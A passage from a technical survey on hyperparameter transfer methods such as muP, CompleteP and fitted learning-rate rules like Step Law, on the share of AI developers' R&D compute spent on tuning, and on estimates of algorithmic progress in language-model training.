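These experiments used a fixed number of updates. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla's rule recommends, most parametrizations had almost the same loss at scale, and only two unstable ones did worse. For developers who train this way, the main benefit of muP would be a more reliable hyperparameter search, with little or no improvement in the final model. The largest models had about a billion parameters, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

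### Weight decay late in training

muP's derivation covers only the early part of training, and real runs last far longer. Kosson and colleagues argue that weight decay takes over later.

The usual version of AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. After a while the shrinkage balances the growth caused by the updates, and the weights settle at a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. An update's size is proportional to $\eta$, so relative to the weights it is

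$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} \propto \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}} = \sqrt{\eta\lambda}.$$

Suppose a developer makes a network 16 times wider. muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16. If the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative updates late in training are four times smaller than in the narrow network, as muP's theory says they should be. With independent weight decay, the developer also multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, and the relative updates do not shrink. Several teams had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay, which was puzzling because it cancels the scaling that muP prescribes.

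Kosson and colleagues trace the problem to muP's assumption that an update lines up with the layer's inputs. That is true when the update comes from a single token, but each batch in their language-model runs held about a million. In a layer of width $n$, every other token's gradient affects a token's output about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as the token's own gradient does, with a random sign. The effects of $B$ other tokens therefore add up to about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the token's own. At a width of 2,048 that is a factor of about 23, so the other tokens dominate and muP's assumption fails. The assumption holds at the start of training only because the gradients of different tokens are similar at that point. In measurements on real runs, the alignment broke down soon after training began, and from then on narrow and wide networks needed equal relative updates.

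By this account, muP's lower learning rate acts as an extra warmup. In a network 16 times wider, the updates begin at a sixteenth of the size they would otherwise have and gradually catch up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP's scaling and adding an explicit warmup that rose exponentially. Learning rates then transferred well, although the warmup needed some tuning and training was less stable at high rates. A linear warmup over half the run worked less well. The largest models in these tests had about a billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens.

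Kalra and Barkeshli found a smaller role for weight decay. Weight decay made losses more predictable, but it could not fix the least stable parametrizations, and some stable ones transferred without it. At 20 tokens per parameter, it made the loss more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. Both explanations could be partly right, because the embedding rate matters most early in training and weight decay acts mainly later.

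Neither team reports a compute saving, but both found that changing a few settings in a standard setup gives most of muP's benefit. muP therefore adds less for developers who already know to make those changes.

### Transfer across depth

CompleteP, an extension of muP, has a clearer measured saving. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that muP's best learning rate shifts when a model gets more layers, so deep models train with poor settings unless the developer retunes them. CompleteP corrects this by changing how much each layer contributes.

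Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running list of values. In a model with L layers, CompleteP divides every block's output by L, up to a constant, whereas an earlier proposal divided by $\sqrt{L}$. Both keep the values from growing out of control, but they differ in what the blocks can learn. Take a simplified block that multiplies its input by two weights and then by $L^{-a}$. For the whole network to change by an amount that doesn't depend on depth, each weight must move by about $L^{a-1}$. Moving one weight then has an effect of about $L^{-a} \times L^{a-1} = L^{-1}$, and moving both has a combined effect of about $L^{-a} \times L^{2(a-1)} = L^{a-2}$, which is $L^{a-1}$ times the single effect. In the earlier proposal, where $a = 0.5$, the combined effect at 100 layers is a tenth of the single one, so the block behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. In CompleteP,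 where $a = 1$, the ratio is the same at every depth, and settings from a shallow model can still suit a deep one.

Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial spread of the weights steady across models with 2 to 128 layers. Dey and colleagues then compared it with muP in models with 1.9 billion total parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model shape | muP loss | CompleteP loss | FLOP saved | Compute-equivalent gain |
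|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers (best shape) | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% | 1.13 |
| 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% | 1.52 |

The gain of 1.13 is the relevant one for a developer who can choose the model's shape. Even with CompleteP, the 179-layer model did worse than the 32-layer muP model. The larger saving therefore matters only to someone who needs a very deep, narrow network, for example because the hardware has little memory.

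The savings were estimated from a power law without the constant E, fitted to only three points. Using Epoch's corrected constants instead gives gains of about 1.17 and 1.63, so the result does not depend much on the choice of formula. The proposal with $\sqrt{L}$, a plausible extension of muP, needed more compute than plain muP.

### Newer architectures and a misleading check

muP does not automatically suit the changes developers have made to the Transformer since 2022. Many models now use grouped-query attention, in which groups of attention heads share some weights to save memory. Chickering and colleagues found that the best learning rate under muP shifts with the number of heads per group, r. Their correction multiplies the shared weights' learning rate by $(1+\sqrt{r})/2$, which nearly doubles it for groups of eight.

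Lingle had earlier found that muP worked with an extreme version in which all heads share. The two results may not conflict, because r rose only from 1 to 16 as Lingle's models grew. The correction for that change is a factor of 2.5, smaller than the fourfold steps between the learning rates Lingle tried.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, had better results with networks that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The theory behind muP does not cover state-space layers, but across seven architectures the original muP rules kept the best learning rate the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. Under the standard parametrization, it shifted in all seven. The runs were short and the learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart, although further tests reached 1.24 billion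 parameters.

In both cases, the usual check of a muP setup, which compares internal values across widths after a few steps, was wrong. Chickering's grouped-query models passed it although their learning rates did not transfer, and Seo's hybrids failed it although theirs did. A developer may therefore have to run learning-rate sweeps at several sizes to confirm that muP works, which adds to the compute the search uses.

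### Fitted rules

The best learning rate also depends on the amount of training text, which muP's theory does not account for. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), Bjorck and colleagues fitted a rule in which the best rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, so training on ten times as much text about halves the best rate.

This matters for muTransfer because its small models are usually trained on much less text than the final model. Bjorck's exponent implies that the best learning rate for the final run of the GPT-3 experiment, on 300 billion tokens, would have been 2.6 times lower than for the proxy runs on 16 billion. Yang and colleagues saw no such trend between their runs on 4 and 16 billion tokens, but the expected shift between those runs is only a factor of 1.6, which a random search over six settings could easily miss.

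Fitted hyperparameter rules handle this by including the amount of text in the formula. The largest effort is Step Law, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, and B is the batch size in tokens. For each combination of N and D, the team trained models on a grid of learning rates and batch sizes to find the pair with the lowest loss.

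They compared the rule with earlier ones on a model they had left out of the fit, which had a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained 120 versions of this model to measure how far each rule's choice was from the best. The last column converts the excess loss into compute using Epoch's corrected constants.

| Rule | Learning rate | Learning rate when N and D both grow tenfold | Excess loss | Compute relative to the best settings |
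|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | falls with the logarithm of N | depends on N | 0.95% | 1.25 |
| Bjorck and colleagues | $N^{-0.23}D^{-0.32}$ | 3.5 times lower | 0.93% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek | $C^{-0.125}$ | 1.8 times lower | 0.93% | 1.24 |
| Porian and colleagues | $N^{-0.36}$ | 2.3 times lower | 0.37% | 1.09 |
| Step Law | $N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}$ | 2.5 times lower | 0.09% | 1.02 |

So at this scale, a developer who relied on one of the older rules would have used about 25% more compute than necessary, and Step Law would have saved most of that extra compute. The test somewhat favors Step Law because it used the same data, architecture and learning-rate schedule used to fit Step Law. OpenAI's rule can't be used for a model of GPT-3's size because, with natural logarithms, its learning rate reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters.

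Step Law appears to contradict Bjorck's rule, since its learning rate rises with the amount of text. The likely reason is that Step Law also makes batches about 3.7 times larger for ten times as much text, and larger batches usually go with higher learning rates. Exponents from different rules are therefore comparable only if the batch sizes change in the same way.

Under Chinchilla's rule, which scales tokens in proportion to parameters ($N$), Step Law and muP lower the learning rate by similar amounts as models grow. Step Law's rate falls as $N^{-0.41}$. muP's hidden-layer rate is inversely proportional to width, so it falls as $N^{-0.33}$ if depth and width grow together. For a model 100 times as large, Step Law's rate is lower by a factor of 6.5 and muP's by a factor of 4.6. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that a developer can always rewrite a fitted rule so that its best settings look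 constant across sizes. The two approaches then differ mainly in where the exponents come from. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) treats them as complementary, with muP covering width and Step Law adding the dependence on data.

### The cost of fitting a rule

Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, which took nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours and cost over $1 million. If the models averaged no more than a billion parameters, the training used at most $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about the compute used to train Chinchilla. The muTransfer search for the GPT-3 experiment used about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, up to 750 times less.

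Whoever fits a rule spends this compute once, and other developers can then use the published formula if it suits their models. Li and colleagues tested Step Law on three other mixes of text, including one that was mostly computer code, and its settings gave losses within 0.25% of the best. On mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the losses were within 0.5%. By the table's conversion, a 0.5% difference in loss is equivalent to about 13% of the compute, which could justify a developer doing their own search for a very large run.

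A developer can also fit a rule with far fewer runs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes on about 120 billion tokens, using up to seven learning rates. They fitted a power law to each loss curve to predict the losses for longer runs, then fitted a parabola to the losses at each size and training length to find the best learning rate. If about an eighth of each model's parameters were active, as in their 4-billion-parameter target model, the 28 possible runs would have taken roughly as much compute as their largest final run. That is a lot of compute for tuning one model, but the rule can be reused for later models.

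### muTransfer against fitted rules

Zhou and colleagues then made the most direct comparison so far. They trained target models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with their fitted learning rate and once with muTransfer. They used an up-to-date version of muTransfer, with adjustments for depth, weight decay and training length, and tuned it on a 2-billion-parameter proxy.

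Zhou and colleagues found that the fitted rule gave better exam results than muTransfer at both model sizes. After a final stage of training on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rule and 42.2% with muTransfer. On a similar exam in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. These scores do not convert into a compute-equivalent gain.

This is evidence against muTransfer as a complete recipe, but it doesn't show that the width rules are at fault. The smaller target was only twice the size of the proxy, so those rules made only small adjustments. The difference could come from the adjustment for longer training or from the initial weights, which the team tuned for muTransfer and left at a fixed value for the fitted rule.

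They also asked why muP's separate learning rates for different layers did not help. When they tuned the rates for the embeddings, hidden layers, output layer and router (the part that assigns tokens to experts) separately, the best rates were all close to the single global rate. In a longer run, separate rates changed the loss by at most 0.01. The team attributes this to a newer design feature that normalizes the vectors compared in attention. Without it, the instability that muP was meant to prevent came back. The result seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that the embedding rate is important, though the two teams used different architectures and ways of scaling the learning rate. A difference of 0.01 is also not negligible, since by the Chinchilla formula it is equivalent to about 10% to 15% of the compute for a model like this one.

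Fitted rules have a stronger advantage when developers run out of new text and train on the same text many times. The best weight decay then changes a lot, and muP does not specify it. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists three conflicting proposals for combining muP with weight decay. One ties the decay to the amount of text, another to both text and model size, and the third to width. None accounts for repeated passes through the data.

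The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes over the text. In the resulting rule, weight decay grows as the number of passes to the power 0.66, so going from 4 passes to 32 raises it almost fourfold. They then refitted the rule to only the smaller runs and tested it on a run with 16 times as much compute, in which a 398-million-parameter model read 100 million tokens 32 times. The fitted settings were close to the best and clearly beat all the muP-based proposals. Baron and colleagues' full recipe lowered the loss by over 0.15, but part of that gain came from averaging the predictions of several models.

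### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what each team compared and the largest scale it reached. The last column gives the compute saving or, if the team did not report one, the result it reported instead.

| Test | Method and baseline | Largest scale | Saving or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Standard parametrization with a rate for each type of layer, against muP | Width of about 16,000, 6 billion tokens | Equal or better transfer |
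| Lingle | muP, against a standard parametrization with one tuned rate | 1.2 billion parameters (10 billion for muP alone) | Lower loss with muP, partly confounded by design |
| Kosson and colleagues | Extra warmup, against muP with independent weight decay | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Similar transfer, less stable at high rates |
| Dey and colleagues | CompleteP, against muP | 1.9 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 11.8% of FLOP at the best shape, 34.4% at 179 layers |
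| Li and colleagues | Step Law, against four earlier fitted rules | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Excess loss of 0.09%, against 0.37% to 0.95%; worth roughly 6% to 18% of compute |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fitted rule, against muTransfer | 12 billion parameters (1.3 billion active), 500 billion tokens | 1.3 and 2.2 points higher on two exams, at 4 billion parameters |
| Kalra and Barkeshli | Standard parametrization with faster embeddings, against muP | About 1 billion parameters | About equal on all three measures |
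| Seo and colleagues | muP, against a standard parametrization, on hybrid networks | 1.24 billion parameters | Best rate stayed fixed with muP and shifted without it |
| Baron and colleagues | Fitted rule, against muP with three weight-decay rules | 398 million parameters, 32 passes over 100 million tokens | Lower loss with the fitted rule |

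## 2023 to 2026: Which developers use hyperparameter transfer, and what tuning costs them

Hyperparameter transfer saves compute only for developers who use it, and it can save at most what they would otherwise have spent on tuning and on badly tuned models. The evidence that developers use it is fairly direct for open models of moderate size. For GPT-4 and xAI's Grok, the only evidence is a bibliography entry and a few lines of code.

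### Evidence of use

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) write in *u-µP* that several open language-model projects had adopted muP by then. The team came from Graphcore, a chip company, and Aleph Alpha, a language-model developer. Their paper shows that Aleph Alpha had some interest in the method, but not that the company used it for a released model.

By 2026, Chickering and colleagues could cite models whose developers had reused a small model's settings without retuning them. The largest had at least 13 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model in the GPT-3 experiment but only a thirtieth as many as the largest Llama 3. In a 2023 project they cite, the best learning rate also carried over between batch sizes and dataset sizes, which does not follow from muP's theory.

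"Using muP" can mean different things because the original recipe does not suit every modern model. Blake and colleagues got good transfer with the setup from *Tensor Programs V*, which used a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. When they switched to a setup like that of Meta's Llama models, the best learning rate changed with the model's width. They fixed this by removing the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers and using independent weight decay. A developer who copied the 2022 recipe without these changes might have spent compute on a search and still ended up with the wrong learning rate.

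Grouped-query attention causes a similar problem. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen3 all use it, and Chickering and colleagues believe their 2026 paper is the first to derive muP rules for it. Anyone who applied muP to such a model earlier had to improvise those rules.

The evidence about OpenAI comes from the GPT-4 report. Blake and colleagues noticed that it lists the muP paper in its references but never cites it in the text. The entry could be left over from a passage that OpenAI cut before publication, or from a bibliography shared with other documents. OpenAI certainly knew about the method, since the GPT-3 experiment used OpenAI's software. OpenAI plausibly tuned GPT-4 this way, but we can't tell from the reference which settings it transferred or from how small a model.

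The code for xAI's Grok model contains multipliers that Blake and colleagues take as a sign of muP. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because the multipliers are part of the model itself. But muP also requires particular learning rates for different layers, and a developer can use multipliers without those rates or without tuning on a proxy. Neither sign shows how much compute was saved.

Other developers have published rules of their own. DeepSeek fitted one in which the learning rate depends only on the compute budget, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more recent one. Zhou and colleagues, who work there, call muTransfer widely adopted but prefer their own rule:

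$$\eta \propto N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}$$

The rule lowers the learning rate by a factor of about 3.7 when the number of parameters and the amount of text both increase tenfold. It was fitted because many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run, sometimes for weeks or months, and lower it only at the end, whereas earlier rules mostly assumed a rate that falls throughout. The rule comes from a research paper rather than a report on a released model, so it is evidence of what the laboratory recommends, but not of what it did for any particular product.

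A developer that publishes a fitted rule may also use muP, so dividing developers into "muP" and "fitted rules" would oversimplify.

### What one search costs

The 7% from the GPT-3 experiment is still the figure usually given for the compute a muTransfer search takes, but it does not represent every search. Blake and colleagues find that developers usually train a few hundred proxy models, which together take a noticeable amount of compute, though usually less than training the final model once.

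Developers need so many runs because the settings interact. Early in training, the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights, which depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the initial spread of the weights. A developer who changes one has to recheck the other. Tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination, so most developers try random combinations instead. Blake and colleagues redesigned the settings in u-muP to be nearly independent. A sweep over the learning rate alone then came close to the lowest loss, which removes most of the runs.

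The search that Zhou and colleagues used for their muTransfer baseline shows how quickly tuning compute can grow, though they were comparing methods rather than trying to save compute. Their proxy had 2 billion parameters and trained on about 200 billion tokens per run, and they considered seven learning rates and seven spreads for the initial weights. Even searching the two settings one after the other would take 13 runs. If an eighth of the proxy's parameters were active for each token, as in the 4-billion-parameter target, those runs would use about two and a half times as much compute as that target's final run, and about as much as the 12-billion-parameter target's.

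### How developers divide compute between experiments and final runs

The compute a company saves with a more efficient hyperparameter search depends on how much of its compute goes to searching. The closest public figures separate final training runs from all other research and development (R&D).

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The estimate starts from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute in 2024. The documents behind those reports went to investors in September, so they include projections for the last quarter.

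Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimated that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, out of about $500 million for all the final runs.

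In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
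| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because much of it is the estimated cost of one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's share assumes that the company spread its research costs over two years. If it had spread them over three, its R&D compute would come to $6 billion, and the final runs would make up 8% of that.

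These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations out of each chip-hour as its final runs did (a hypothetical figure), final runs would account for 17.5% of R&D FLOP instead of 9.6%, which is still a small minority.

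More recent figures mostly separate R&D from serving users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D spending for that year at about $9 billion. Its 2025 figures for Anthropic, again from press reports, are $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving users. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to the filing for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

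A rough calculation suggests that final training runs are a small part of Anthropic's R&D compute too. According to the company's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). At the speed Meta's chips reached on Llama 3 and a price of $2 per chip-hour, $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $140 million. If R&D took at least half of the $8.9 billion, one such model cost at most about 3% of six months' R&D compute. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Anthropic's chips and prices differ from Meta's and its largest models may be well above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

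None of these breakdowns separates hyperparameter search from other experiments. Denain and Wu describe the remainder as experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of new ideas and models that companies never release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports slightly more detailed estimates from Anthropic for one week in July 2026, in which safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute and R&D carried out by AI itself took about 12%. But those categories describe what the work was for or who did it, and tuning could fall under either. The share of compute that frontier developers use for tuning is not public.

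The costs of individual searches limit how large tuning's share of R&D spending is likely to be. If OpenAI had run a search for every model it released in 2024, and each had cost 7% as much as the final run, as in the GPT-3 experiment, the searches would have totaled about 0.7% of its R&D spending. If each had cost as much as the final run, which is more than Blake and colleagues consider usual, the total would have been 9.6%. Tuning the many smaller models that never become products would add to this, but small models are cheap to tune.

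### From a tuning saving to a budget saving

Let s be the share of all compute that a developer would spend on tuning without transfer, and suppose that transfer makes tuning k times cheaper. The same work then takes $1 - s$ of the old budget for everything other than tuning, plus $s/k$ for tuning. The old budget therefore stretches by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

The values of s in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any company. Yang and colleagues found a k of roughly 10 when they compared muTransfer with a full-size search on small translation models.

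| Share spent on tuning (s) | Tuning 2 times cheaper | Tuning 10 times cheaper | Tuning free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The last column gives the upper limit, $1/(1-s)$, and a tenfold saving in tuning compute already comes close to it. The very large ratios between the compute used by full-size and proxy searches therefore matter little here. That ratio was about 7,000 in the GPT-3 experiment, but for a developer that uses 10% of its compute for tuning, a 7,000-fold saving stretches the budget by a factor of 1.11, compared with 1.10 for a tenfold saving. To stretch it by a factor of 2, the developer would have to be using at least half of its compute for tuning, which is hard to reconcile with how much compute searches take.

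Tuning's share of compute, s, depends on which total it is measured against. If tuning took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, it took only about 7% of all OpenAI's compute, because the company also used compute to run models for users. For a developer who would otherwise have guessed the settings, s is close to zero, so there is almost no tuning compute to save.

More compute for experiments does not speed up research in proportion, either. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In that model, 10% more R&D compute with the same researchers gives about 4% faster progress. The exponents are assumptions, but some diminishing returns are likely because a company also needs ideas to test.

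### What a better final model is worth by comparison

A compute-equivalent gain in the final model works differently, because it multiplies the whole run. If better settings are worth a factor of 1.13, as CompleteP was over muP at the best model shape, the developer gets that factor whether tuning takes 1% of the company's compute or 20%. To get the same factor from cheaper tuning, with the savings spread evenly over everything the company does, tuning would have to take at least 11.5% of the budget and then become free. (Strictly, the factor applies to the main training on text. The final runs in Denain and Wu's estimates also include later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and nothing in the muP tests shows that those gain as much.)

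The comparison can reverse when measured in money. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in 2024, so making all of them 13% larger would have cost about $65 million, or a little over 1% of its R&D compute spending. The table's middle case, a tuning saving of 9% of R&D compute, would have been worth $450 million, enough to make the final runs nearly twice as large.

This should not be counted as a twofold gain from transfer, though, because OpenAI could also have doubled its final runs by cutting its other R&D by about a tenth. It did not, presumably because it expected the experiments to be worth at least as much or lacked a large enough cluster. Compute saved on tuning is quite valuable, about as much as any other R&D compute, but it should be counted in the R&D budget rather than in the final model's multiplier.

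Outsiders can't yet check either kind of gain at the largest developers. OpenAI published the trend in its training loss over time in November 2026. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's trend in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Better tuning should lower the loss, but so do larger budgets, better text and new architectures, and a chart of loss over time does not separate their effects.

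## 2025 and 2026: Dividing algorithmic progress among its sources

Researchers can still use published models to estimate how much compute all training improvements saved together, because newer models need less compute to reach the same loss. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to divide that total among its sources. One team estimated Chinchilla's share separately, but nobody has estimated muP's.

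### How fast the required compute has fallen

The usual total comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected test results for language models published from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They took the Chinchilla formula, dropped E because their data could not determine it, and let both penalties shrink over time:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

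Y is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how fast the two penalties fall for a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text.

For text, the fitted values were $\beta$ = 0.040 and b = 0.036, so one year of progress lowers the data penalty as much as multiplying the text by $e^{0.036/0.040}$, or about 2.5. For parameters, the values were 0.068 and 0.004, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by only 1.06. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.6, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to many random samples of the data gave a median of 8.4 months, which people usually round to 8. At about that pace, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023.

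The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 190, and one of 4.5 months by a factor of 17 million. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. They also point out that no comparison in their data shows a saving near 22,000, a figure that comes only from extrapolating the yearly rate.

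Later work has not narrowed the range. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collects estimates of algorithmic progress whose central values run from 3× to 20× per year, and gives a wider interval for the 2024 result, from 1.5× to 64× per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which directly compares models of similar ability, also finds a very wide range, and has too little data to test whether the gains depend on the amount of compute.

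### Do developers with better methods use less text?

The formula assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result, because developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work.

Suppose the developers with the best methods train on less text because they can beat their competitors without more. Models trained on little text will then perform surprisingly well, so the fit will underestimate how much extra text helps, making $\beta$ too small. The yearly rate of progress is $b$ divided by $\beta$, so the estimated rate will be too large. If the developers with the best methods instead use the most text, the estimated rate will be too small.

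Whitfill thinks either is possible but finds slight evidence for the first. Controlled experiments that keep the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, roughly nine times the value in the fit. Taken at face value, the experiments imply that progress was nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. The halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the factor of 22,000 would shrink to about 3.

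Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are other explanations for the low $\beta$. Most of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, a range in which Ho and colleagues found that steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. Dropping E can also lower the exponent, though Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they put it back. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the fit gave 93% when developers with better methods used less text (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they used more (a correlation of 0.5). These numbers depend on how much developers' methods are assumed to differ, which nobody has measured.

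Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, but still thinks algorithmic progress was severalfold each year, because different approaches give similar rates. Their agreement is only modestly reassuring, since all the approaches use data on published models and the same bias could affect them all.

### From a factor of 10 to a factor of 3,360

Experiments avoid this problem. In a study published in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues replaced individual parts of a modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed. The model had 3.6 million parameters, and they retuned the learning rate after each change.

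Most of the gains were small. Moving the normalization layers to the start of each block gave a 1.87-fold gain, using the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67, a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. When the team reversed four improvements at once, the combined gain was only 1.33, although the separate gains multiplied to 3.55. The total was 7.9 even when it included the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

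The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to explain how a factor below 10 could become thousands. The reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. Because the exponents differ, the gain from using a Transformer instead of an LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold. The team extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which it took as typical of notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times.

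| Source | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The value in the last row is close to the measured 1.33 multiplied by 2, the factor for mixture-of-experts models that the team took from other people's papers.

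An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930 for the same period. For 2017 to 2025, it assumed a larger budget of $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and so gave a total of 21,400, including a factor of nearly 10 from Chinchilla.

The total depends heavily on the extrapolation. According to Ho's essay, the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves by about five orders of magnitude. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the curve's coefficient fixed instead, the total ranged from 17 to over 2 million.

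They also compare their total with the 22,000 as if both covered 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues' figure starts in 2014. Extending it back to 2012 at the same pace would give about 90,000. The experiments still make a large total plausible, but the two totals do not confirm each other.

### Chinchilla's gain as a function of compute

The 3.7 for Chinchilla is a calculation and involved no training runs. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to find how much compute the best allocation would need to match the loss under Kaplan's rule. The ratio of the two budgets is

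$$M(C) = 1.85 \times 10^{-20}\,C\left(\frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.34}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

The terms in brackets are the parameter penalty and the data penalty under Kaplan's rule. Their exponents are the rule's exponents multiplied by those of the loss formula (0.73 × 0.34 = 0.2482 and 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.0756). The power 6.512 is 1/g from the first section.

At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the parameter penalty is 0.09 and the data penalty is 0.43, so nearly all the avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Under Kaplan's rule, ten times as much compute lowers the data penalty by only 16%, whereas the best allocation would lower the whole reducible loss by 30%. The gap between them therefore widens as budgets grow.

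The two rules agree near $10^{19}$ FLOP, where M is 1. M rises to 3.7 at the team's 2023 budget, 11 at GPT-3's, 26 at PaLM's and 84 at Llama 3's. For very large budgets M grows as $C^{0.508}$, and the paper approximates it as $6.13 \times 10^{-12}\,C^{0.508}$ above about $10^{23}$ FLOP. This approximation leaves out the parameter penalty, so at $10^{23}$ FLOP it gives 3.0, while the full formula gives 7.3.

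### What the 3.7 assumes

The calculation uses the rounded 2022 coefficients and assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule. The next table tests both assumptions at the same budget. All the gains except the 3.7 are this reference's calculations. The corrected gains use Epoch's 240-run refit.

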